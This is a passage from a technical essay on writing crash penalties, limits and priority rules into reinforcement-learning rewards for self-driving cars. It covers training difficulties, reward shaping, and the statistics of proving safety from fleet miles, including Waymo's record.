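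The commission also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but this may not rule out the lowest-total rule, because the commission accepts that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several lives are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

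The comparison with vaccination fails if the same people are worse off every time. When the car takes the lowest-total position beside the lorry, the cyclist bears 8.4 of the 9.4 units of risk, and someone who cycles everywhere is always in the cyclist's position. A designer can still reasonably use the lowest total as the main rule, since it prevents the most harm. But the rule needs a cap on the risk to any one person, and a check that cyclists and pedestrians, each counted separately, are safer than they would be among human drivers.

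## Penalty, limit or order of priority: three ways to write the safety requirement

A designer can set a fixed penalty for each crash, and the crash rate then depends on what the car learns in training. Another option is to set a limit on the crash rate, in which case training adjusts the penalty until the car meets the limit. The designer can also rank safety above progress and comfort, so that no gain in either justifies a loss of safety. "At least as safe as the average human driver" can be written in any of these forms, but the resulting cars may drive differently.

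### Fixing the crash rate

Under a fixed penalty C, training maximises the progress reward minus C points per crash. The alternative is to maximise progress subject to a crash rate no higher than the benchmark. If J is a policy's average progress reward, D its crash rate and η the limit, the task is to

maximise J subject to D ≤ η

Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. The most widely used way to solve such problems, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The training program combines the reward and the limit into one score,

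J − λ × (D − η)

and alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, then compares the crash rate with the limit. If the car crashes too often, λ goes up. If the car is within the limit, λ comes down, though never below zero.

The multiplier λ is a crash penalty. Since λη is the same for every policy, policies differ only in their progress reward minus λ points per crash. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case in which λ stays constant.

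Suppose training can produce two policies. The benchmark is 3.32 crashed vehicles per million miles, or 2.06 per million kilometres. The fixed penalty is 485,000 points, so a policy that earns one point per kilometre breaks even at that crash rate.

| Policy | Progress points per million km | Crashes per million km | Score with the fixed penalty | Within the limit of 2.06? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
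| Brisk | 1,300,000 | 2.4 | 136,000 | No |
| Patient | 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 78,500 | Yes |

The brisk policy scores higher under the fixed penalty, although it crashes 16% more often than the benchmark. The time it saves earns it 1.3 points per kilometre, more than the designer assumed when calculating the penalty. Only the patient policy meets the limit. λ would start at 485,000 and rise for as long as training produced the brisk policy. The two policies tie when λ reaches 600,000 points per crash, and the patient one scores higher above that. The limit therefore implies a penalty of about that size, which the designer did not need to know in advance.

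Strictly speaking, the best solution under this limit mixes the two policies. A car that drove briskly on a randomly chosen 32% of its trips would crash at exactly the benchmark rate and make more progress than under the patient policy alone. No value of λ singles out that mixture, because at λ = 600,000 every mixture scores the same. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this flaw and adds that random choices are hard to defend in autonomous driving, where people want accountability.

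In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem by making λ an input to the policy and continuing to update λ while the system is in use. They prove that this meets the requirements in the long run. In a car, however, every crash-free month would lower λ and make the driving less cautious. It seems better to choose the patient policy and give up a little progress.

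### What a limit leaves open

It is easier to hold someone to a limit than to a penalty. Other people can check whether a car has more than 2.06 crashes per million kilometres, and raising that number visibly weakens the requirement. Cutting a penalty from 600,000 points to 485,000 weakens the requirement too, but Ramirez and colleagues observe that such a change can pass for routine tuning. They also describe a search for the penalty that would shrink a neural network to a target size. The search took seven training runs, while a constrained method can take only one. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that meets a limit in training may violate it on new data.

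The worst weakness of a limit is that further safety earns nothing once the car is within it. Suppose the patient policy is compared with a third one that crashes 0.5 times per million kilometres and earns 980,000 points. Under the limit, the patient policy wins because it makes 2% more progress, even though it crashes nearly four times as often. With the fixed penalty, the safer policy wins by 737,500 points to 78,500. A designer can avoid this weakness by keeping a penalty for every crash, at its official cost or higher, and adding the limit on top.

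A limit on the average crash rate also lets a car offset dangerous driving in one place with very safe driving elsewhere. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that addresses this by giving each situation its own multiplier, so the penalty for risk can be higher outside a school than on an empty road.

### A test of limit against penalty

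Li and Okhrin put a limit of this kind on the accumulated risk score of their policy, EthicAR, and adjusted a multiplier during training to enforce it. The score combines each road user's collision probability and likely harm. To estimate the probability, their software checked at each moment whether the car's planned path would overlap with another road user's predicted path. If so, it converted the distance between them into a probability, allowing for uncertainty in the prediction.

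Li and Okhrin also trained a version that subtracted the same risk score from the reward, with no limit. The table gives the average risk to other road users in the 75 test scenarios.

| Training | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR without extra practice on risky moments | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| EthicAR without memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
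| Risk score subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

The full system beat the weighted sum at every limit, and a tighter limit made it safer. But without the extra practice or the memory, the constrained versions did about as well as the weighted sum or worse, and tightening the limit didn't reliably help. Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that training will meet it. In the training runs that Li and Okhrin plotted with the limit at 1.0, only the full system ended within it.

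The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the weighted sum, because Li and Okhrin report only one version of it for each way of scoring risk, and a heavier weight might have narrowed the gap. A limit of 0.6 on an accumulated risk score doesn't correspond to any human crash rate, so a designer who wanted to enforce a benchmark with such a limit would first have to work out how the score relates to crashes.

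### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* describes how Censi, Slutsky and colleagues specified the behaviour of self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The rule against harming people, for example, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

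One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranking rule. When every rule has its own rank, this is lexicographic order. The highest-ranking rule on which two outcomes differ decides between them, just as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary. If collisions rank above comfort, even the smallest increase in collisions outweighs any gain in comfort.

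Ranking collisions above lane markings lets a car cross a double white line to avoid an obstacle, and nobody has to decide how many crossed lines equal one crash. But a ranking can also lead to a worse crash. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it. With a single rule against collisions, the car planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave it more room to brake. With at-fault collisions ranked above others, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. A strict ranking of fault over harm would lead to the same choice however much worse the crash was.

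Their production cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. They want national regulations to settle the safety and liability priorities after public debate. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on rulebooks, allows the order of the groups to change with the situation.

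### Why strict priority keeps the car parked

Censi and colleagues use their rules to score outcomes. Most trips end without a collision, so most outcomes tie on the top rule and the lower rules determine their ranking. But a car must act before the outcome is known. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a crash, ties almost disappear, and strict priority amounts to an infinite crash penalty. A 10 km trip at the average human rate has a 1 in 48,500 chance of a crash, and a parked car has a lower one, so the car would stay parked. If it had to make the trip, it would crawl, because slowing down to remove even a billionth of the risk would take priority over avoiding any delay.

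The solution is a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces the risk in each rule with the excess risk:

excess risk = the larger of (risk − threshold) and 0

Every option below the threshold scores zero, so the next rule breaks the tie. With a crash rule first and progress second, the ranking gives the same answer as a limit whenever some option meets the threshold. When none does, a limit alone doesn't determine a choice, but the ranking still selects the option that exceeds the threshold by the least.

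### A hierarchy that is still a weighted sum

In 2025 Abouelazm and colleagues applied the idea of ranked rules to a reward function. Traffic rules, progress and driving risk have a weight of 1, speed and lane position 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. Arriving, colliding or leaving the road ends the run and has a weight of 50. They ranked progress high because, if it had the lowest weight, the car might learn never to move.

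This avoids the parking problem by giving up strict priority. The car loses at most 0.0625 points per step for discomfort and 50 points for a collision at top speed, so 800 steps of maximum discomfort count as much as that collision. Under strict priority, no number of uncomfortable steps would count as much as a collision.

The function's risk term for coming too close uses a required gap that is partly fixed and partly dependent on speed. The speed-dependent part covers, for instance, the vehicle ahead braking as hard as it can while the car accelerates for another 0.3 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars with and without this term at seven simulated junctions that had no traffic lights, then tested them at three others.

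| Traffic density | Collisions, without and with the risk term | Left the road, without and with | Reached the goal, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5%, 19.6% | 0.2%, 7.3% | 64.0%, 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9%, 30.5% | 0.1%, 8.9% | 45.5%, 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7%, 38.8% | 0.0%, 12.8% | 36.3%, 48.4% |

The risk term cut the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, but the share of runs that left the road rose by almost 10 points, offsetting nearly half of the improvement. The experiment provides little evidence about the hierarchy, because every version used the same weighting scheme. It does show that warning a car about danger before a collision helps it learn, but even the best version collided in a fifth of its runs in the lightest traffic.

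### Measuring the worst outcomes

A designer can look at the worst outcomes instead of averaging over all of them, as the expected return does. Value at risk at 99% is the level of harm that 99% of outcomes do not exceed, but it does not measure how bad the remaining 1% are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in that worst 1%.

Wongpiromsarn uses an invented example to show how much the measure matters. A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches pedestrians on the pavement. Someone might step out by accident, and others might cross if the car slows and they think it is giving way. Wongpiromsarn defines harm as the square of the impact speed.

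| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Average harm | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently looks much worse than carrying on when the two are compared by their average outcome or their worst 1% of outcomes, but better when they are compared by their worst 0.1%. If the highest-priority rule allows any option with a collision chance of up to 0.1%, the car carries on, since that breaks no other rule. If the rule allows no risk, the car either brakes hard or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane.

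A threshold of 0.1% is far too lax. On roads other than freeways, human drivers have about 0.08 police-reported crashes with pedestrians per million miles. A car that accepted a 0.1% chance of a crash each time it met a group of pedestrians would have more of these crashes than human drivers do, unless it met such a group less than once in 12,500 miles.

CVaR is less useful for whole trips because crashes are rare. At the average human rate of one crash per 48,500 trips, the worst 1% is 485 trips, only one of which contains a crash. If CVaR counts only crash harm, it equals the average multiplied by 100, so it ranks policies in the same order as the average does. If it covers the whole return, using it is much like multiplying the crash penalty by up to 100. Focusing on fatal crashes alone would require a tail of about one trip in 9.5 million.

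It suits single manoeuvres better, where the chance of a bad outcome may be one in a hundred. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies it to a car merging onto a highway between two others. Avoiding a collision ranks first, then not forcing the car behind to brake, then keeping a three-second gap, then comfort. The planner measures the first three by CVaR over simulated drivers who respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all.

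### Which form to use

A weighted sum suits things people are willing to trade off, such as minutes, comfort, fuel and dented bumpers. A crash rate that a carmaker has promised to a regulator should be set as a limit, with a separate limit for each kind of crash and each group of road users that has a benchmark. Otherwise, pedestrian deaths could rise unnoticed while total deaths fell.

An order of priority is most useful when traffic rules conflict and in emergencies where every option exceeds the limit. It can also combine a limit with a penalty. The top rule minimises any excess over the crash limits, and the rule below it maximises a return in which every crash is still penalised by at least its official cost. The limits then need to be set as carefully as any penalty, because the car will accept any delay to remove a tiny excess, but below the limits only the penalty makes it drive more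 safely.

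## Training with a penalty for an event that almost never happens

A correct crash penalty is very large and almost never applies, and ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly with that combination. An average human driver would incur the 485,000-point penalty about once in 48,500 trips of 10 km. If engineers simply enter that number into standard training software, the car may learn to stay parked, or the software may shrink the penalty without warning.

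### Why the car stays parked

At the start of training, a policy steers and accelerates more or less at random. If it hits something every 100 metres, each kilometre earns one point and loses 4.85 million, while a parked car scores 0. Almost any change that makes the car move less raises its score, so training soon produces a car that doesn't move. The collision rate and the average speed fall to zero together, which makes the problem easy to recognise.

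Parking is the right choice for a car that drives badly, but a parked car gets no practice, so its driving never improves. Many designers avoid this problem by using a tiny crash penalty, which then stays in the reward function permanently. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

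Recordings of human driving can help at the start of training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play with and without them. In tests with rule-based traffic, policies trained on 100 maps without human data caused a collision 28.9% of the time. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this rate to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Using 1,000 maps and no human data reduced it further, to 5.8%.

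In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a model of human driving as an anchor. At every training step, they penalized the policy for assigning actions different probabilities than the human model did. This should also discourage parking, since people rarely stop for no reason in moving traffic. With this anchor, they could remove the reward for reaching the goal without making the driving less realistic. They wanted realistic simulated traffic, though, and a permanent anchor changes which policy scores best. A designer who uses one only to get training started should remove it later.

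Under the full penalty, even a competent initial policy that crashes once every 1,000 km scores far below a parked car. The designer therefore has to raise the penalty in stages, keeping it below the number of kilometres the car currently covers between crashes. If the car drives 10 km between crashes, a penalty of 5 points leaves it half of its reward. Once it reaches 20 km, the penalty can rise to 10. Raising the penalty from 5 to 485,000 points takes about 17 doublings, and the policy has to halve its crash rate before each one.

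Knox and colleagues regard the reduced penalty as temporary reward shaping, which ends when the penalty reaches its true value. The best policy is then the one the designer specified, but training has to continue at that value long enough for the car to learn it. If training stops three doublings early, the car learns to accept eight times as much crash risk as it should for the same gain.

### Too few crashes to learn from

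As the policy improves, crashes nearly disappear from its training data. Suppose each update uses 1,000 trips driven at the average human crash rate. About 98% of updates will contain no crash, so the penalty will have no direct effect on them. In most of the others, a single crash will lower the average score by 485 points, although the true expected loss from crashes is 10 points per trip. Estimating that loss to within about one point would take nearly 5 million trips. During training, the score will therefore stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

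More computing power helps, but not enough. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a system from the carmaker Xiaomi that trained in 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel, for up to 22 seconds per update. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, each update covers up to about 36,000 km of driving. A policy as safe as an average human driver would crash about once in 13 such updates, and fewer than 200 times in the entire training run.

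A large penalty also makes future reward hard to predict. Most of these training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the car will collect from its present situation on. Near a possible collision, the correct estimate drops sharply within a few metres, and neural networks fit such abrupt changes poorly. In Cai and Hsu's crowd-driving system, the car loses 36,500 points for a collision at top speed but at most 4 points per step for driving too slowly.

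Cai and Hsu split the critic's value estimate into two parts, one for speed and smoothness and one for collisions, and the network learns them separately. For each part, it predicts whether the value is zero and, if not, how large it is. The two parts add up to the original estimate because the total reward is the sum of the two rewards. With a fixed crash penalty, a designer could go further and have the critic predict only the probability of a crash, then multiply it by the penalty afterwards, so that the network would never have to output a huge number.

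DriveZero's critic has eight parts: one for collisions and leaving the road, one for reaching the goal, and six for driving quality. The policy still learns from their sum, so the split doesn't change what counts as good driving. The split also doesn't make up for a lack of crashes in the training data, because the critic needs examples of collisions to learn to estimate them.

A training system can get more examples by reusing the informative ones. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a simulator and training system from Applied Intuition, samples stretches of driving more often when the outcome differed more from the critic's prediction. Crashes usually differ a lot, so they are sampled more often. To avoid making crashes seem more common than they are, TerraZero gives frequently sampled stretches less weight in each update. This correction is partial at first, so a stretch sampled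 ten times as often as average starts with about 1.4 times its proper influence, which falls to 1.05 by the end of training.

Designers can also add dangerous situations to the training environment. Wu and colleagues fill their streets with construction sites, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. In DriveZero's simulator, 3% of the vehicles that start ahead of the car are candidates for emergency braking. Each candidate has a 5% chance of braking at every step, and there are five steps a second, so nearly all of them brake within 22 seconds.

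Adding hazardous scenes to the training gives the car good practice at braking, but it can distort the effect of the penalty. The frequency of hazards doesn't change the best response to one the car can see, but it does change how cautious the car should be about hazards that are hidden or still to come. If 3% of the vehicles ahead soon brake violently in training, the car should learn to leave a larger gap than it would in real traffic, and with a full-size penalty the gap may be very large. The designer can correct this by giving the added scenes less weight, or by finishing the training with hazards at realistic rates.

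Near misses provide a more frequent training signal than crashes. Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. DriveZero scores this time along with comfort, speed and three measures of lane and road position. The reward function multiplies the six scores, each between 0 and 1, so a zero for time to collision makes that step's quality reward zero, however comfortable the ride is.

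### Software that shrinks the penalty

Reward clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range, can remove most of a crash penalty. In Knox's example, clipping cuts the collision penalty from 1,000,000 to 1, so the number of successful trips needed to offset one crash falls from a million to one. If multiplying the penalty by a thousand changes nothing in an otherwise identical training run that includes crashes, the software is probably clipping it. The remedy is to switch clipping off and divide all rewards by the same constant, which preserves their proportions.

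Standardisation can have a similar effect even without clipping. Many programs, including DriveZero's, measure how much better or worse each action did than expected, then subtract the batch average and divide by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of N steps, no single step can lie more than about √N standard deviations from the average. DriveZero's batches have 20,480 steps, so the limit is about 143. Once one crash dominates a batch, making the penalty ten times larger hardly changes the standardised values. The values for the other steps shrink to almost nothing, so the policy learns very little about ordinary driving from that batch.

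DriveZero and TerraZero also cap the size of each change to the network. This does little harm when the collision penalty is a point or two, but with a full-size penalty the cap would mainly shrink the updates from batches that contain crashes. Larger batches and a scale that stays the same across batches would reduce both problems. For the critic, Wu and colleagues use PopArt, which tracks the running average and spread of returns and trains the network on standardised values. Whenever the average or spread changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to points, stay the same.

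### Consequences that arrive late

Discounting shrinks a penalty according to how far away it is. The table assumes ten steps a second.

| Discount factor per step | Time until a reward keeps 10% of its value | Weight of a crash one minute ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 0.24% |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 55% |

The length of a time step matters as much as the discount factor. TerraZero and DriveZero both use a factor of 0.99, but TerraZero takes ten steps a second and DriveZero takes five, so a reward is discounted to 10% of its value when it is 23 seconds away in TerraZero and 46 seconds away in DriveZero.

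Most collisions follow within seconds of a mistake, and discounting barely affects those. It matters more for decisions whose danger comes later, such as taking a route with a difficult junction or setting off into fog. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the penalty for a crash one minute ahead shrinks to about a 400th of its full value. When discounting causes this problem, the car handles emergencies well but keeps getting into them.

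Many reward functions with small crash penalties rely on the loss of the rest of the trip to deter crashes, but discounting also weakens this deterrent. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future steps together count as much as 100 immediate ones. At ten steps per second, a car that crashes at the start of a 20-minute trip loses the equivalent of only ten seconds' driving, plus the explicit penalty.

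Knox recommends comparing finished policies by their undiscounted returns, even if the learning algorithm discounts to keep training stable. The designer should also work out how many seconds the algorithm's discount factor covers. Raising the factor to 0.999 lets the algorithm account for rewards further ahead but makes learning noisier.

Short simulations need similar care. Each TerraZero run lasts 25.6 seconds, and a program that treats the end of a run as the end of the trip assigns no value to anything that would have followed. When time runs out, Wu and colleagues add the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. They leave it out only when a run ends for a reason other than the time limit.

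### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for near misses are hints, so they can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

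F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over a whole trip, the intermediate potentials cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a trip can end, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the car started, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank. The terms cancel in the same way with discounting.

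Suppose the potential is −5 when the time to collision is under two seconds, and 0 otherwise. A car that closes in too fast loses 5 points at once, so the algorithm gets feedback before any crash. The car gets the 5 points back if it backs off. It also gets them back if it crashes, but then it receives the 485,000-point crash penalty. With an ordinary penalty of 5 points per near miss, the car would never get the points back, so twenty harmless near misses would cancel the reward for 100 km of driving, and the car might learn to avoid busy streets altogether.

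Basing the bonus on a potential also closes a common loophole. In one of Knox's examples, a program on a grid earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away. It can score without limit by going back and forth, so it has no incentive to reach the goal. With a potential, each step back subtracts what the step forward earned.

Knox warns that people often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, including that the learning program stores a separate value for each situation instead of using a neural network. The best policy stays the best, but a network with limited training may still learn a different one. Knox also notes that such shaping is equivalent to giving the learning program better initial estimates, so it can't replace experience of real crashes.

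### Tuning by trial and error

Few driving researchers have used these safeguards. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers and found that 13 clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did. The shaping encouraged behaviours such as staying near the lane's centre, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

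They examined eight of those 13 papers in detail. None separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were guaranteed to be harmless. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One, on a racing game, reported that the cars took poor lines through bends partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

The audit found that all eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. This risks overfitting, where a reward function suits the algorithm, training time and test roads that the designer happened to use, but fails elsewhere. Knox's slides report an experiment on this from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 paper by Serena Booth and colleagues. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

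The experts wrote reward functions for a simple simulated creature that has to find food and water, and 68% of the experts overfitted their functions. One expert tried a function that scored 138,092 on the true measure of success with a standard algorithm, but then chose another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. When the food and water were 15 steps apart instead of five, 53% of the experts had written functions whose best possible policy did badly.

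Most of them (83%) had ranked the creature's possible states and given the better ones more points, without working out how the points would add up over time. The creature can then score more by staying beside the water than by walking a long way to the food. A driving reward that gives a few points for every safe second has the same weakness. The experiment used a toy problem, and a driving team has far more time to test its reward function, but the team also has many more weights to set correctly.

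Recent driving papers show similar problems. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies through self-play for 100 billion steps, some with a simple reward and others with added terms for comfort and lane position. Both kinds rarely collided with traffic that drove the way they did, but did much worse against rule-based traffic. Sisask and colleagues report that their policies' faults include reward hacking at traffic-light stop lines.

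A team that judges rewards only by a benchmark can end up dropping a safety rule. In a separate experiment, DriveZero added a reward term for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six benchmark scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points out of 100, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations. The version used for the main results has no red-light term.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. Designers may tune hints freely if they keep them in a function separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward when a policy's behaviour reveals something they had failed to value. Knox and colleagues also recommend plotting the true return beside the shaped return during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the policy is exploiting the hints.

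### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems get round most of the difficulties of a full-size penalty by using a small one.

| System | Method | Collision penalty | Reward for reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero, from Wu and colleagues | Self-play from scratch | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 per metre per second | 1 |
| *DriveZero*, teacher policy | Reinforcement learning from scratch, in scenes taken from recorded traffic | 1 | 0.5, plus up to 1 for driving quality |
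| SPACER, from Chang and colleagues | Self-play anchored to a model of human driving | 0.75 | Varied between experiments |

In TerraZero, a car loses 5 points for violating a stop line and at most 4 for hitting something at 36 km/h. In DriveZero, a car standing correctly in its lane could earn the full point for driving quality. If so, a car that drove and crashed in about one of every four 22-second runs would score the same as one that stood still.

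Designers also reuse weights from earlier work. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes its values for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal from an earlier paper, and Wu and colleagues follow the reward design of Gigaflow, Apple's self-play simulator. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a weight that helped one policy learn can become a standard without anyone defending it as a measure of harm.

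Another approach is to train the policy to imitate human drivers, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The policy can already drive before it receives any penalty, so it avoids the problem of learning to stay parked. Hongchen Li and colleagues' *PlannerRFT* (2026) works this way. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on a standard planning benchmark, it scored 84.5 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car, while TerraZero scored 94.2 with no human driving data. Starting from imitation is convenient, but it no longer seems necessary for a high score.

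End-to-end systems, which drive directly from camera images, often learn from rewards indirectly. DriveZero first trains a teacher that receives the exact positions of everything around it. A camera-based student then learns to copy the teacher's paths and to score its own proposals for safety, progress and comfort. The student never receives the crash penalty itself, so even a perfect penalty for the teacher wouldn't cover crashes that happen because the student failed to see something.

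*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reduces this gap by letting the student drive in simulation while the teacher provides the actions it would have taken in the same situations. The student's average collision speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the same kind of network trained to imitate human driving. The faster collisions involve about seven times as much kinetic energy, which a count of collisions would not show.

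None of these systems shows whether a policy can learn under a penalty of 485,000 points, and Knox and colleagues left that to future research. It is probably most practical to train a capable policy with a small penalty, as these systems do, and then raise the penalty in stages, using a separate collision estimate and enough dangerous scenes.

A designer could also apply the full crash penalty while the car is driving, without retraining the policy. At each step, an optional part of DriveZero's teacher compares its preferred action with up to 63 alternatives. It simulates each one for a second, adds the critic's estimate of the reward after that, and switches only if an alternative is clearly better. Using the full penalty in this comparison would require extremely accurate collision estimates. Overestimating the chance of a crash by 1 in 100,000 would subtract 4.85 points from an action's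 score, as much as the car earns in nearly 5 km.

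## Checking that the trained car has the risk that was specified

A crash penalty specifies how much risk is acceptable, but the trained car may crash far more or far less often than specified. Gigaflow's simulated cars, for example, crashed far less often than their reward function required. The designer therefore has to measure the trained car's crash rate, which takes an enormous amount of driving because the worst crashes are so rare.

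### How many miles a test needs

If a car averages λ crashes per mile, and one crash doesn't make another more likely, the probability of driving n miles without a crash is

P(no crash) = e^(−λn)

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a crash. The 95% upper bound is the crash rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

upper bound on λ = 3/n

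Showing that a car is no worse than human drivers requires n to be at least 3 divided by the human rate. The table uses the national benchmarks given earlier. Its last column assumes 4 million miles a week, roughly the distance Waymo (2026) reported for its fleet in June.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles to show the car is no worse | Crash-free miles to show it is five times as safe | Time to show it is no worse |
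|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 3.32 | 0.9 million | 4.5 million | 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.11 | 27 million | 136 million | 7 weeks |
| Fatal | 0.0169 | 178 million | 888 million | 44 weeks |

Even a good car can easily crash before it covers the distance in the third column. The chance of covering it without a crash is only 22% for a car twice as safe as human drivers, and 55% for one five times as safe. After a crash, the test can continue over a longer distance. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A single fatal crash therefore raises the distance needed from 178 million miles to 281 million.

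Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this problem widely known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human record. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Their distance is longer than the 178 million miles above because they used the rate of deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is lower than the rate of vehicles in fatal crashes. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers cannot prove safety before launch by test driving alone.

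Fleets have grown a lot since then. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles takes 16 months, but 11 billion still takes more than 50 years. A large improvement is much quicker to demonstrate than a small one.

These calculations all assume that the car doesn't change during the test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats every software release as an abrupt change in risk. It also allows for the possibility that a version trained mainly on Phoenix streets will do worse in San Francisco. A release driven 4 million miles a week for three months covers about 52 million miles, which is enough for the serious-injury test but less than a third of the distance needed for the fatal-crash test.

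### Waymo's record

Waymo has the longest public record for testing this arithmetic. Its latest figures, published on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault but leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police files wouldn't list an untouched car either.

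| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The first row implies that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. With three crashes, the upper bound is 7.8 divided by 271 million miles, or 0.029 per million miles. That is about a seventh of the benchmark, so luck can't explain the difference.

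Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had no such crashes in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so having none is strong evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

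The independent study by Teoh and colleagues also found a large reduction. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on what people report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re has studied third-party liability claims with Waymo. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% below the human rate and there were no injury claims. The larger study of 25.3 million miles, which Waymo (2024) announced that December, found the reductions of 88% and 92% given earlier. There were nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have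 had about 75 and 25. The injury count is small, but its upper bound of 6.3 is still only about a quarter of the number expected for human drivers.

### What the data show about deaths

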